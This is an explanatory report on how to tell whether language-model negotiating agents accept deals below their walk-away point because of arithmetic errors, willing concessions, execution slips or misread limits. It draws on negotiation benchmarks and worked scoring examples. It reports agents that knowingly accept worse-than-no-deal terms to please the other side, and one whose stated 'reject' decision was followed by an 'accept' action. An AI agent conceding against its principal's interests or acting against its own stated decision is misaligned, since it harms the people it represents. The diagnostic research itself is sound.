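# Calculation errors and willing concessions when language models accept deals worse than no agreement

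## What a deal below the walk-away point is, and the ways a model can reach one

In a multi-issue negotiation, the parties settle several questions together, such as price, delivery time and warranty, and either sign the whole package or sign nothing. Each question is called an issue, each possible answer is an option, and a deal picks one option for every issue. The parties usually weigh the issues differently. For example, a supplier may care a lot about price and hardly at all about contract length, while its customer has the opposite priorities. Each side can then concede on the issue it cares less about.

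Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can conduct such negotiations on someone's behalf. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell for about seventy people for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals totalling more than $4,000. An agent can fail the person it acts for by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. It may have miscalculated the deal's value, or it may have valued the deal correctly and accepted anyway. The acceptance message is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which of the two happened.

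### The payoff table and the walk-away point

Experimenters make the value of a deal measurable by handing each negotiator a payoff table, a private list of points for each option on each issue. The practice comes from the classroom. Susskind (1985), in *Scorable Games*, described a teaching game in which six parties bargain over the building of a deepwater port and score points for the settlement they reach, and Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had language models play scored games of this type. The value of a deal is the sum of the points for the options in it. With five issues,

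S = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅

where v₁ stands for the points that the chosen option earns on the first issue, v₂ for the points on the second, and so on. When the experimenter's own code computes S from the payoff table, the result is the true score. The value that the model itself states for the deal when asked is the reported score, and the two can differ.

The walk-away point, written τ (tau), is the lowest score at which a deal is as good as no agreement. Papers also call it the threshold, the reservation value or the reservation price. It depends on what the negotiator would do if the talks failed. The best of those fallback plans is usually called the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The *reservation price* entry from the Program on Negotiation, a teaching and research consortium at Harvard Law School, describes how the limit may be a package when there are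 several issues, such as the lowest salary, benefits and responsibilities a candidate would accept. A points system reduces that package to a single figure.

The Program on Negotiation's *BATNA Basics* (2012) gives the example of Jim Shapiro, who owned 49% of a construction company and whose partner offered him $8.5 million for his shares. His alternative was a lawsuit with roughly a 70% chance of $10 million, a 30% chance of $3 million and legal costs of $500,000. The lawsuit's expected value, in millions of dollars, was 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 = 7.4. Shapiro refused the offer and went to court, which made him $1.1 million worse off in expectation. This report is about the opposite mistake, accepting a deal worse than the alternative. Both mistakes can be identified by comparing the offer with the alternative. A model in an experiment normally doesn't have to estimate the value of its alternative,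 because the experimenter tells it τ.

Suppose, then, that a model negotiates for a supplier with the following payoff table. The highest possible total is 100.

| Issue | Options and points | Customer's offer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $50 (34), $46 (22), $42 (0) | $46 | 22 |
| Delivery time | 8 weeks (18), 6 weeks (12), 4 weeks (8), 2 weeks (0) | 4 weeks | 8 |
| Warranty | 1 year (16), 2 years (7), 3 years (0) | 3 years | 0 |
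| Payment due | 30 days (20), 60 days (14), 90 days (0) | 60 days | 14 |
| Contract length | 3 years (12), 2 years (9), 1 year (0) | 2 years | 9 |

The true score of the offer is 22 + 8 + 0 + 14 + 9 = 53. The supplier's walk-away point is 55, and under its instructions it also receives 55 points if the parties reach no agreement. By accepting, the model leaves the supplier two points worse off than if it had refused. A deal like this, with S < τ, is a below-limit deal. The price and payment terms are middling, so the shortfall is apparent only when the points are added up. Changing the delivery time from four weeks to six would raise the total to 57, so the offer is easy to fix while there are turns left.

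In *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests adapted from business-school cases, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) state the same idea formally. They define a party's surplus as the value of the deal to that party minus the value of its BATNA, and hold that a negotiator should not rationally accept a deal worth less than the BATNA. The supplier's surplus here is 53 − 55 = −2. Zhu and colleagues count a tie, here a deal worth exactly 55, as complying with the BATNA. They exclude ties from the zone of deals that benefit everyone, reasoning that an indifferent party may prefer to walk away and avoid the effort and risk. They also assign a value of minus infinity to any outcome that contains a deal-breaker, a term a party will not accept under any circumstances. In an ordinary points table, a package could contain such a term and still add up to more than 55, so an experimenter whose scenario has deal-breakers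 must check for them separately.

The 53-point deal is a loss only under two assumptions, which a careful experimenter states in the instructions. The first is that no agreement is worth 55 points. If the prompt gives a minimum of 55 but doesn't say what happens when talks fail, a model could reasonably suppose that failure earns zero and accept 53 as the better result. The second is that the payoff table is complete. In real commerce, a supplier may gain from keeping a customer happy. If that goodwill were worth 5 points, the offer would be worth 58 and the model would be right to take it. Erdogan and colleagues rule this out in their bargaining game by telling the model in the prompt that there is no additional reward for agreement, equality, fairness or the other agent's payoff. Under such a rule, a model that gives up 2 points for the sake of the relationship is simply 2 points worse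 off.

### Four ways to accept 53 points

The transcript shows that the supplier's model accepts the offer, and the experimenter's code shows the 53. At least four different things could have led the model to accept.

| Cause | Score the model arrives at | How it comes to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 57 | It reads 12 points for delivery where the table has 8, and 57 clears the limit |
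| Willing concession | 53 | It recognises that 53 is worse than no agreement and accepts "to keep the relationship" |
| Execution slip | 53 | It concludes "reject" and then sends "accept" |
| Misread instruction | 53 | It treats 55 as a target to aim for, and 53 as close enough |

In a **calculation error**, the model works with a wrong score, which it may state outright or imply, for instance by writing that the offer "meets our minimum". The error can arise in three ways. In the table above, the model misreads a row: it has the right term, four weeks, but takes the 12 points for six weeks. It can also mistake which terms are on the table. Suppose the customer offered a two-year warranty earlier and has since moved to three years. A model that still uses the old offer will compute 22 + 8 + 7 + 14 + 9 = 60, which is the correct sum for an outdated offer. The model can also take all five numbers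 correctly and misadd them, for example by carrying an extra ten and arriving at 63.

The wrong total does not always show where the error occurred. If the customer's earlier offer had included delivery in six weeks, a model that confused the two offers would have reached 57, the same total as a model that misread the row. The two errors can be told apart from the working, where "four weeks, 12 points" indicates a misreading and "six weeks, 12 points" indicates confusion about the terms. A model can also reach a total of 53 and then assert that 53 is above 55. This is a calculation error too, because stating that the deal clears the limit implies a score of at least 55.

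In some games the negotiator has no points table and must work out its own profit, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining in supply chains, describes a buyer that, without any persuasion from the other side, proposed to take 40 units for $2,400. The buyer reasoned that this "allows for a small profit margin", but the expected revenue was $2,160.63, so it stood to lose $239.37.

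Errors can also lower the total. A model that miscalculates a 57-point deal as 53 will refuse it and lose the 2 points it would have gained over no agreement, and a count of below-limit deals will not include that loss. In the running example, an error has to raise the total by at least 2 points to produce the bad acceptance. With a smaller or downward error, the offer still looks worse than no agreement.

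In a **willing concession**, the model values the deal correctly but accepts it anyway, to reach agreement or to please the other side. Valuing the deal correctly means only that the model states 53, or would if asked, and implies nothing about what the model experiences. The definition also includes the reason for accepting, which has to be inferred from what the model writes and from how its choices change with circumstances. This makes a willing concession harder to establish than a calculation error, which is visible in the written arithmetic.

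People do something similar. The Program on Negotiation describes a common aversion to impasse, which may lead negotiators to lower their demands and even their reservation price to secure any agreement. Lowering the reservation price differs slightly from accepting a deal below it. A negotiator who has talked herself down from 55 to 50 would say that a 53-point deal meets her limit. A model can do the same in its reasoning by deciding midway that 50 is acceptable "given the circumstances". If its payoffs have not changed, its true limit is still 55, and it conceded when it revised the figure to 50.

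In an **execution slip**, the model scores the deal correctly, decides to refuse it, and then issues the opposite action. Erdogan and colleagues give a clear example from a game about a single price. A buyer that valued an item at 41.4 faced an asking price of 55. In its private explanation, it calculated a result of −13.6 and ended with the words "reject instead", but the decision it returned alongside was to accept. A reader needs both the explanation and the decision to identify the slip, because the decision alone looks like a willing concession and the explanation contains no error.

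Some mismatches of this kind come from the experimenter's set-up. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), on bidding in auctions, warns that asking for the answer before that reasoning is closed off can replace the conclusion it had reached. A program that searches replies for the word "accept" could also count "I cannot accept this" as an acceptance. It is worth reading the raw reply before attributing a slip to the model.

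The model may calculate the score correctly but misread the instruction, treating the limit of 55 as a target. The supplier should refuse any deal below its limit, whereas a target is a result it would like and often falls a little short of. Negotiation prompts often contain both kinds of number. The prompt in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), written for a broker that hires carriers, lists a minimum rate, a maximum rate labelled as the budget ceiling and a target rate labelled as the ideal settlement. Labels like these help distinguish limits from targets. Without them, a line such as "your minimum score is 55" next to an instruction to get the best deal possible is easier to misread, and a model may conclude that 53 is close enough.

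By contrast, the prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, puts the limit under the heading "Hard Rules". It forbids the buyer to accept any price above the limit and explains that such a purchase yields negative utility, which is worse than the 0 the buyer gets without a deal. A model that accepts a higher price under these instructions is less likely to have misunderstood the limit, though it may still have done so.

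Misread instructions and willing concessions are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the model reports 53 in both cases. The difference is that a model making a willing concession recognises that no agreement would be worth more to the supplier, whereas a model that has misread the instruction counts the deal as a gain. Asking "What does your side receive if there is no deal?" is therefore often more useful for identifying the cause than asking again about the score.

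### What depends on the cause

The right remedy depends on why the model accepted the deal. A calculator can fix addition errors, but it does little for a model that added correctly and then accepted a bad deal anyway. It also gives the wrong score if the model enters the terms of an outdated offer. The experimenter can avoid this by supplying the score, which means computing it in code from the actual offer and showing it to the model before it decides. Neither a calculator nor a supplied score fixes an execution slip, where the action sent differs from the model's stated decision. That requires a check that the two match. A misread instruction calls for a clearer prompt.

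The cause also matters because only a willing concession is evidence that the model is ready to yield. A company whose purchasing agent accepted forty deals below its walk-away point in a month might conclude that the agent is too eager to please and that suppliers could learn to exploit it, but this would be wrong if the agent had been misreading a column. Mistaking willing concessions for arithmetic errors is arguably worse, because a company that responds by installing a calculator will believe it has solved the problem even though the agent is still willing to concede.

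*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) argues that a study reporting only mean behaviour in a bargaining game cannot distinguish a preference from a non-response, meaning a model whose choices do not react to the payoffs. A model that accepts every offer will accept many below-limit deals, but it would be odd to call these concessions when the model would have accepted generous offers in the same way. Evidence of a preference requires acceptances that change when the payoffs change.

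A single deal can also involve both a calculation error and a willing concession. Suppose the model counts 9 points for delivery instead of 8 and gets a total of 54 instead of 53. It notes that 54 is under the limit and accepts for the sake of the relationship. The error did not produce the acceptance, since both totals are under the limit. Either label alone would misdescribe the deal, so it is better to record both and note which was enough to bring about the acceptance.

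A case is harder to classify when either cause alone would have led the model to accept. For example, a model might misread the row, calculate a score of 57 and accept without hesitation, when it would also have accepted the correct score of 53 to avoid an impasse. The transcript shows the error, which fully explains the decision, but not the willingness to concede. That willingness would appear only if someone corrected the score and put the same offer to the model again.

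## What the record of deals shows before the model is asked anything

The first step is to recompute the true score of every deal that came up in the negotiation, including the offers the model refused, the ones it proposed and the one it accepted. A short script can do this, and the result doesn't depend on the reasons the model gave.

The script also reports each offer's margin, S − τ, which is negative for a below-limit deal. Suppose the supplier's negotiation went as follows, with τ = 55.

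| Turn | Offer (price, delivery, warranty, payment, contract) | True score | Margin | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier: $50, 6 weeks, 1 year, 30 days, 2 years | 34 + 12 + 16 + 20 + 9 = 91 | +36 | Own proposal |
| 2 | Customer: $42, 4 weeks, 2 years, 60 days, 2 years | 0 + 8 + 7 + 14 + 9 = 38 | −17 | Refused |
| 4 | Customer: $46, 4 weeks, 2 years, 60 days, 2 years | 22 + 8 + 7 + 14 + 9 = 60 | +5 | Refused |
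| 6 | Customer: $46, 4 weeks, 3 years, 60 days, 2 years | 22 + 8 + 0 + 14 + 9 = 53 | −2 | Accepted |

The last row shows a loss of two points. The full log also shows that the model turned down 60 points shortly before it accepted 53. On turn 4, it may have been holding out for more or scored the offer too low. Refusals like this one are the most useful part of the record, but published counts usually leave them out.

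### The scorable-games benchmark and its "wrong deals"

Abdelnabi and colleagues made an early and much-copied count of below-limit deals, using scored games they built for language models. Their main game has two wordings with the same points. In one, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen and negotiates with the ministry that would fund it, the city's governor, a workers' union, the neighbouring cities and an environmental group. The six parties have to settle five issues: the government grant, the location of the facilities, the environmental impact, compensation for the neighbouring cities and the rules for hiring. Two issues have three options, two have four and one has five, so there are 720 possible deals.

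Each party can score at most 100 points. If the talks fail, each party receives its walk-away point. These range from 30 for the governor to 65 for the ministry, and Eventix's is 55.

Eventix opens by proposing its ideal deal, as the prompt requires. The agents then take four turns each, 24 in total, in random order. On each turn, an agent sees the six most recent messages and either supports a deal or suggests another. At the end, Eventix proposes a final deal, which passes if it meets the limits of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each set-up 20 times.

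The researchers defined the rate of "wrong deals" as the share of proposals worth less to the proposer than its own walk-away point, and treated it as a measure of whether the models were calculating correctly. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-4, 4% for Llama 3 70B, 11% for Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, 13% for Gemini Pro, 16% for Llama 2 13B and 19% for GPT-3.5. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but later studies still use the metric.

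Of the 720 deals in the payoff tables, 366 are worth less than 55 points to Eventix, so an agent picking deals at random for Eventix would break its limit about half the time. GPT-3.5 did much better, but it still broke its own limit in almost one proposal out of five.

### Does the rate measure calculation?

The transcripts give some support to the view that models accept bad deals because they miscalculate. Abdelnabi and colleagues show GPT-3.5 agents assigning the wrong points to options, adding incorrectly and misjudging whether a total meets the minimum. One agent scored a package at 100 points three times, although the published tables put its value between 48 and 77, depending on the party.

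This large error would not have counted as a wrong deal. The package falls below the limit only for the ministry, and the agent was playing a different party, so its true score was still above its own limit. The metric counts an error only when it leads the agent to a deal below that limit. An agent that keeps proposing its own favourite package will never produce a wrong deal, however badly it adds, so a low rate of wrong deals can come from this behaviour as well as from sound arithmetic.

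A high rate is ambiguous too, because the prompts pushed the agents to compromise. They described each agent as "very open to any compromise" that would secure a deal above its minimum, and told it to accommodate the others' preferences. They also forbade any deal below the minimum and gave the payoff for no agreement, so an agent that knowingly accepted less was breaking a rule. But a model that follows the general advice better than the specific rule would make wrong deals even if its arithmetic was correct.

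One published example looks like a willing concession. In a game where another party had instructions to be greedy, the agent playing Eventix correctly calculated its score for a package as 29 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 49. It noted that 49 was below its minimum of 55 and proposed the package anyway. Abdelnabi and colleagues comment that compromising agents may "over-compromise".

Eventix, however, earns a bonus of 10 points if all five other parties agree, and their tables show that all five would have agreed to this package. It is worth 75 points to the ministry (minimum 65), 54 to the neighbouring cities (minimum 31), 100 to the environmental group (minimum 50), 46 to the governor (minimum 30) and 51 to the union (minimum 50). With the bonus, Eventix would have received 59 points, four more than from no agreement. The agent mentioned the 59 points in a muddled passage that also gave its minimum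 as 49.

The agent could not see the other tables, so the proposal was a gamble. Eventix would get 49 points if the deal passed with one party against it and 59 if it passed unanimously. If q is the chance that everyone agrees, given that the deal passes, the gamble beats the 55 points from no agreement on average when 49 + 10q > 55, or q > 0.6. A script that only sums the table would record a six-point loss. The experimenter has to code every rule that affects the payoff, including conditional bonuses, before classifying any deal as below-limit.

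Abdelnabi and colleagues also varied the number of players while keeping the issues and points fixed. With three players, 11% of GPT-3.5's proposals were wrong, and with six players 19% were. Mixtral's rate rose from 3% to 11%, while GPT-4's stayed between 0.1% and 1.4%. Each agent had the same five numbers to add in every version, so harder sums can't explain the increases. The agents may have conceded more because they had more parties to satisfy, or they may have confused the terms because they had more competing packages to track. The larger games also added parties with different point tables and limits, and agents may make more errors when playing some of those parties.

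Bad acceptances are hard to study mainly because the benchmark doesn't contain any decisions to accept. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the agents never vote. The code compares the final proposal with each party's limit and votes for them. If Eventix's last proposal is below its own limit, the code counts Eventix as opposed and the deal fails. This protected the agents from their own mistakes, but the group lost deals as a result. When Abdelnabi and colleagues put GPT-3.5 in Eventix's seat and GPT-4 in the other five, the success rate fell from 81% to 50%.

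A proposal is also weaker evidence than an acceptance, because an agent may propose a deal it would not accept in order to see how the others react, while accepting a deal ends a real negotiation.

García and colleagues then tried the game with a single agent, which played the leading company and proposed deals without hearing from anyone else. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a wrong-deal rate of 11.2% in the six-party game and 0% alone. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all six seats and the second only one. Playing alone also removes both the social pressure to concede and the rival packages that an agent might mix up, so the result fits concession and one kind of calculation error about equally well.

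### What the replications found

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models. The lowest rate of wrong deals was 0.19%, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. That is one wrong deal in 520 proposals (20 games with 26 proposals each). The highest rate was 23.64%, from Mixtral 8x7B.

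The table compares the three studies on models that at least two of them tested, and includes the extremes. All figures are percentages of proposals.

| Model | Abdelnabi and colleagues | García and colleagues | Carrasco Pollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 11.15 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 7 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 7.3 | 0.96 |
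| Llama 2 13B | 16 | – | 17.92 |
| Phi-4 | – | 8.84 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | – | 14.2 | 11.15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 | – | 23.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | – | 48 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | – | – | 0.19 |

The broad pattern, in which weak models break their limits more often than strong ones, is believable. The 7B model's rate of 48% is close to what random choice would give in Eventix's role. Smaller differences between models mean little, because GPT-4o mini's rate is four times as high in one replication as in the other, and Phi-4's is eleven times as high. The prompt may explain part of this variation, since GPT-4o mini's rate ranged from 1.92% to 11.15% when García and colleagues changed which reasoning steps they asked for. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also ran several of the larger models at reduced numerical precision to fit their hardware, which may have hurt Mixtral's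 performance.

A low rate of wrong proposals isn't enough to recommend a negotiator, because an agent that rarely concedes anything will also have a low rate. In the 2026 replication, Phi-4 hardly ever went below its limit, but only 25% of its games ended in an acceptable deal. Mistral-Small made wrong proposals 11.15% of the time but succeeded in 80% of its games.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found faults in the original scoring that anyone writing a similar script could repeat. The paper describes a deal as acceptable when it "exceeds" the thresholds, while the code also accepts a deal that equals them. The difference matters because agents often aim for the limit itself. In another of the published transcripts, Eventix's agent computes 44 for one package, which is too low, and adjusts the terms to reach exactly 55, Eventix's limit. The code counts the new package as acceptable to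 Eventix, and although it isn't acceptable under the paper's wording, it is not a below-limit deal either.

The second fault is that the original evaluation script lowered Eventix's threshold by 10 points for the unanimity bonus, whether or not the other parties all agreed. It would pass the 49-point package described above, where Eventix would have earned the bonus, but also a 49-point package that the union opposed, which would leave Eventix six points worse off than no agreement. The script should add 10 points to Eventix's score only if the other five parties clear their limits. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues left the threshold at 55.

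The script also substituted an agent's last readable proposal when it could not read the final one, so the recorded score could belong to a deal that the agent had already abandoned. A diagnosis of below-limit deals needs a separate category for unreadable replies. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues changed how their code handled badly formatted answers, which had been exposing private reasoning to the other agents. After the change, the wrong-deal rate rose from 17.92% to 25.51% for Llama 2 13B, with 40% of its games discarded as failures, and fell from 23.64% to 20.14% for Mixtral.

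### What each cause predicts

Calculation errors and willing concessions both produce below-limit deals, but they make different predictions about the offers just above the limit.

Take the calculation error first. Let the score that the model arrives at be S + ε, where S is the true score and ε is the error. Assume that the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model wants to respect its limit, so it accepts when S + ε ≥ τ. The probability that it accepts is

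P(accept) = P(ε ≥ τ − S) = Φ((S − τ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 4, the supplier's model accepts a 53-point deal when its error is at least +2, which happens 31% of the time. It accepts a 45-point deal only when the error is at least +10, which happens 0.6% of the time. By symmetry, it refuses a 57-point deal, two points better than no agreement, 31% of the time.

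A model may instead score every deal correctly but be willing to give up as many as k points, its slack, to reach agreement. It then accepts whenever S ≥ τ − k. With a slack of 6, it accepts every deal worth at least 49 points and never refuses one above its limit.

A model with both faults accepts when S + ε ≥ τ − k, which has probability Φ((S − τ + k)/σ). The table gives the acceptance rates for the supplier, whose limit is 55.

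| True score | Error only (σ = 4) | Slack only (k = 6) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.6% | 0% | 16% |
| 49 | 7% | 100% | 50% |
| 53 | 31% | 100% | 84% |
| 55 | 50% | 100% | 93% |
| 57 | 69% | 100% | 98% |
| 61 | 93% | 100% | 99.9% |

If the limit is 55, an agent that miscalculates without bias turns down 57 as often as it accepts 53. An agent that willingly concedes only makes the second kind of mistake. Wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of offers that beat no agreement, are therefore the evidence that distinguishes the two, and an experimenter who logs only accepted deals loses it. The wrong-deal rate also can't settle the question that Abdelnabi and colleagues used it for, because a list of proposals leaves out the packages that an agent considered and wrongly rejected.

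A few offers are enough to show the difference if they are close to the limit. If the model's only fault is unbiased error with σ = 4, the chance that it accepts nine separate 57-point offers in a row is 0.69⁹, or about 4%. Nine straight acceptances would count fairly strongly against that explanation. At 61 points the same test would need 44 offers, because a model with this error accepts 93% of them.

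With enough offers at different scores, the record also gives estimates of both k and σ. The acceptance rate passes 50% at a true score of τ − k, and it rises more steeply around that point when σ is smaller. Suppose τ is 55, and the model accepts half of the 49-point offers and 84% of the 53-point offers. The slack k is then 55 − 49 = 6. A rate of 84% corresponds to one standard deviation above the 50% point, so σ is 53 − 49 = 4.

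The normal curve is only an approximation, because real errors tend to change the total by particular amounts. Reading the wrong row of the supplier's delivery options, for example, might change it by 4 or 6. The estimates also assume that the model treats each offer independently, which is doubtful within a single conversation, so it's better to spread the offers over many separate negotiations.

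### Where the two patterns overlap

The model's errors may not average to zero. Suppose it overestimates every deal by μ points on top of its random error. The probability that it accepts a deal becomes Φ((S − τ + k + μ)/σ), which depends on k and μ only through their sum. Acceptances and refusals can show that the sum is 6, but a model that overestimates every deal by 6 points accepts deals with the same probability as one that knowingly gives up 6 points. A model that has misread its limit as a target can produce the same shift.

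If the bad acceptances cluster around one option, a misreading is a more likely cause than a willing concession. Suppose the supplier's model always misreads four-week delivery as 12 points, and so accepts the earlier 53-point offer. A different offer, with a price of $50, delivery in six weeks, a two-year warranty, payment in 90 days and a one-year contract, is also worth 53 (34 + 12 + 7 + 0 + 0). It doesn't include four-week delivery, so the model scores it correctly and refuses. A conceder with a slack of 6 decides by the total alone and accepts both offers.

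Looking only at accepted deals can also make an unbiased calculator appear to inflate its totals systematically, so a fair check of the model's arithmetic has to include the offers it refused. With σ = 4, the unbiased calculator's errors average zero across all the 53-point offers it sees. But it accepts only the offers it overestimates by at least 2 points, and its errors on those average +4.6, so the reported scores for accepted deals average 57.6. The same selection affects proposals, because an agent that compares several packages tends to pick one it has overrated.

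Refusals are also ambiguous. Good negotiators turn down acceptable offers when they expect better ones, and those refusals should not be counted as calculation errors. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a game in which, unlike in the original benchmark, the agents vote. Five parties negotiate over five issues for up to 15 rounds, and a deal needs four acceptances. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. Two others are told to bargain hard and, by default, to reject a package that barely clears their limit. Across the six model set-ups, these hard bargainers refused between 47% and 81% of the offers above their own limits. One agent refused a package worth 77 because it thought 92 was still within reach.

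A refusal is more informative in the last round, when the model can't be holding out for a better offer. In a two-party negotiation, a model that refuses 57 points in that round gets 55. When several parties vote, even a last-round refusal is harder to interpret. In one final round, an agent reasoned that the saboteur would probably reject the deal, so it would fail however the agent itself voted. But a single rejection was not enough to block a deal. The agent was wrong about the voting, and may still have calculated its score correctly.

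Sarker and colleagues also ran two of their models with and without extended reasoning, in 200 games each. The next table shows the share of agreements in which a party accepted less than its limit, along with the hard bargainers' refusals of offers above their limits.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Agreements with a below-limit acceptance | Refusals of offers above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
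| GPT-5.4-Mini | On | 14.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Off | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | On | 0% | 80.9% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | Off | 45.9% | 62.8% |

Agreement rates alone would have made the results look better than they were. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of its games, but the honest parties gained an average of only 4.8 points each over no agreement. With reasoning, it reached a deal in slightly fewer games, 95.5%, but the honest parties' average gain rose to 16 points each.

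Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini accepted more bad deals and refused more good ones, which is what larger calculation errors would produce. Grok-4.1-Fast also accepted more bad deals, but it refused fewer good ones. That could mean it was more willing to concede, or that it scored deals in general too high.

This evidence is at most suggestive. The refusals come from only two of the four honest parties, and many were strategic. A model without extended reasoning may be worse at holding out for a better deal, and would then refuse less often for reasons unrelated to its scores. The offers also differed between runs because the models in each run wrote them. A cleaner comparison would give each version identical offers, a few points above or below the limit, in the last round of a two-party negotiation.

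## Testing whether the model can score a deal outside the negotiation

Acceptances and refusals alone don't show whether a model overestimates every deal by 6 points or knowingly gives up 6 points. The second step is to test the model's scoring in a fresh conversation, where it has the payoff table but no customer to please or deal to accept. If it also scores the offer wrong there, a calculation error becomes the likely explanation for the bad deal.

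### Four questions about one offer

The experimenter can test each step in valuing an offer separately. For the supplier's 53-point offer, the questions might look like this.

| Question | Material in the prompt | Correct answer | What a wrong answer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many points do you get for delivery in four weeks? | Payoff table | 8 | Misreading the table |
| What are the terms of the customer's latest offer? | A short exchange containing two offers | $46, 4 weeks, 3 years, 60 days, 2 years | Confusing the offer with an earlier one |
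| How many points is this offer worth? | Payoff table and the five terms | 53 | Failing to combine lookup and addition |
| Is a deal worth 53 points better or worse for you than no agreement? | The original instructions | Worse | A wrong comparison or a misread instruction |

The prompts for the last two questions contain the correct terms or score, so a mistake on an earlier question can't affect the answers. Code can check every answer. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used the same principle in eight games, including a negotiation. A model can choose a good move after nonsensical reasoning, so the models answered small factual questions before each move, and a program marked the answers.

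The third question requires both lookup and addition. Asking for 22 + 8 + 0 + 14 + 9 with no table tests the addition alone, but the combined question is still needed because a model can do each step separately and still fail when it has to do both. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of 100 words, each with a value between −99 and 99, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or add two numbers. When they had to do both and keep the total, their accuracy fell as the turns went on.

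The supplier's table has only 16 options, so the experimenter can ask about all of them. Full coverage matters because a model that always misreads one cell will still have a fairly high average accuracy. It takes 149 correct answers in a row, or about nine passes through the table, to be 95% confident that the accuracy is above 98%.

For the totals, it's best to use offers a few points above or below the limit and record the size and direction of each error. The average error estimates μ, the model's systematic overestimate. If μ and the slack, k, add up to 6 points based on the acceptance record, and the model overestimates offers by 4 points on average in the scoring test, then k is about 2 points, provided the model makes the same errors when it negotiates.

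### What GPT-4 got wrong

Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, ran tests of this kind on models that are now several generations old. They built 35 tasks from four collections of negotiations between people. In these negotiations, campsite neighbours divided food, water and firewood; partners divided books, hats and balls; and others traded artifacts or agreed the terms of a job. In most of the tasks, the model took the place of one party and answered questions about the negotiation without making any decisions in it.

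GPT-4, the strongest model tested, averaged 81% on questions about the context stated at the start, which a simple program could have answered perfectly. It averaged 65.3% on questions about the finished dialogue, where it had to extract the deal or compute its value.

| What GPT-4 had to state | Campsite | Books, hats and balls |
|---|---|---|
| Its own points for each item | 100% | 100% |
| The highest total it could get | 33% | 34% |
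| The terms of the final deal | 92% | 95% |
| Its own total for the final deal | 8% | 66% |

The 65.3% is the average of the four figures in the last two rows. GPT-4 correctly stated what each item was worth and usually what it had received, but it often got the total wrong. In one campsite dialogue, the player got one food package worth 3 points, two water packages worth 5 each and two firewood packages worth 4 each, for a total of 3 + 10 + 8 = 21. GPT-4 did worse on questions like this than always giving the most common answer, which would have been right 14% of the time.

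GPT-4 failed mostly because the prompt asked for a single number and no other text, which left it no room to write out the sum. When Kwon and colleagues told it to think step by step, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the arithmetic tasks they tried. A scoring test should therefore allow the model as much working as it had in the negotiation. A test that demands a bare number would find calculation errors in a model that normally writes out its sums, and one that allows unlimited working could miss errors in a model that had to answer the customer immediately.

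Kwon and colleagues also found that GPT-4 became less accurate about its own preferences as it saw more of the dialogue. Before the campsite dialogue began, it always identified its most and least valuable items correctly. Partway through, it was right about the most valuable item 90% of the time and the least valuable 75% of the time. In the job negotiations, the drops were smaller, from 89% to 86% and from 97% to 92% respectively. These questions involve no arithmetic. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the models attend more to recent messages, which helps them infer their partner's priorities but makes them less accurate about their own.

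In a separate exercise, the models wrote the next message in a negotiation. The researchers noticed that the models tended to agree even to unfair offers, and that changing the prompt did not easily stop this. This looks like willing concession, but the researchers did not check whether the models had valued those offers correctly. The prompt asked for a concise reply, which again left the models little room to calculate, so either willing concession or calculation errors could have produced the agreement.

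### From one lookup to a whole deal

A small error rate on single lookups becomes a larger one for a whole package. Suppose the model reads each row of the payoff table correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all five rows of an offer correctly is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so it gives about one offer in ten the wrong score even if it never adds incorrectly. The supplier's negotiation had four offers and therefore twenty lookups. The chance of getting all of them right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

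The independence of these errors is an assumption. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that it roughly holds for carry errors caused by a column adding up to exactly 9 or 10. Misreadings may be more closely linked, since a model that has misread a value often repeats the mistake. This makes little difference for a five-issue offer, because the share of offers the model scores correctly must lie between 90%, if the errors never coincide, and 98%, if they always do.

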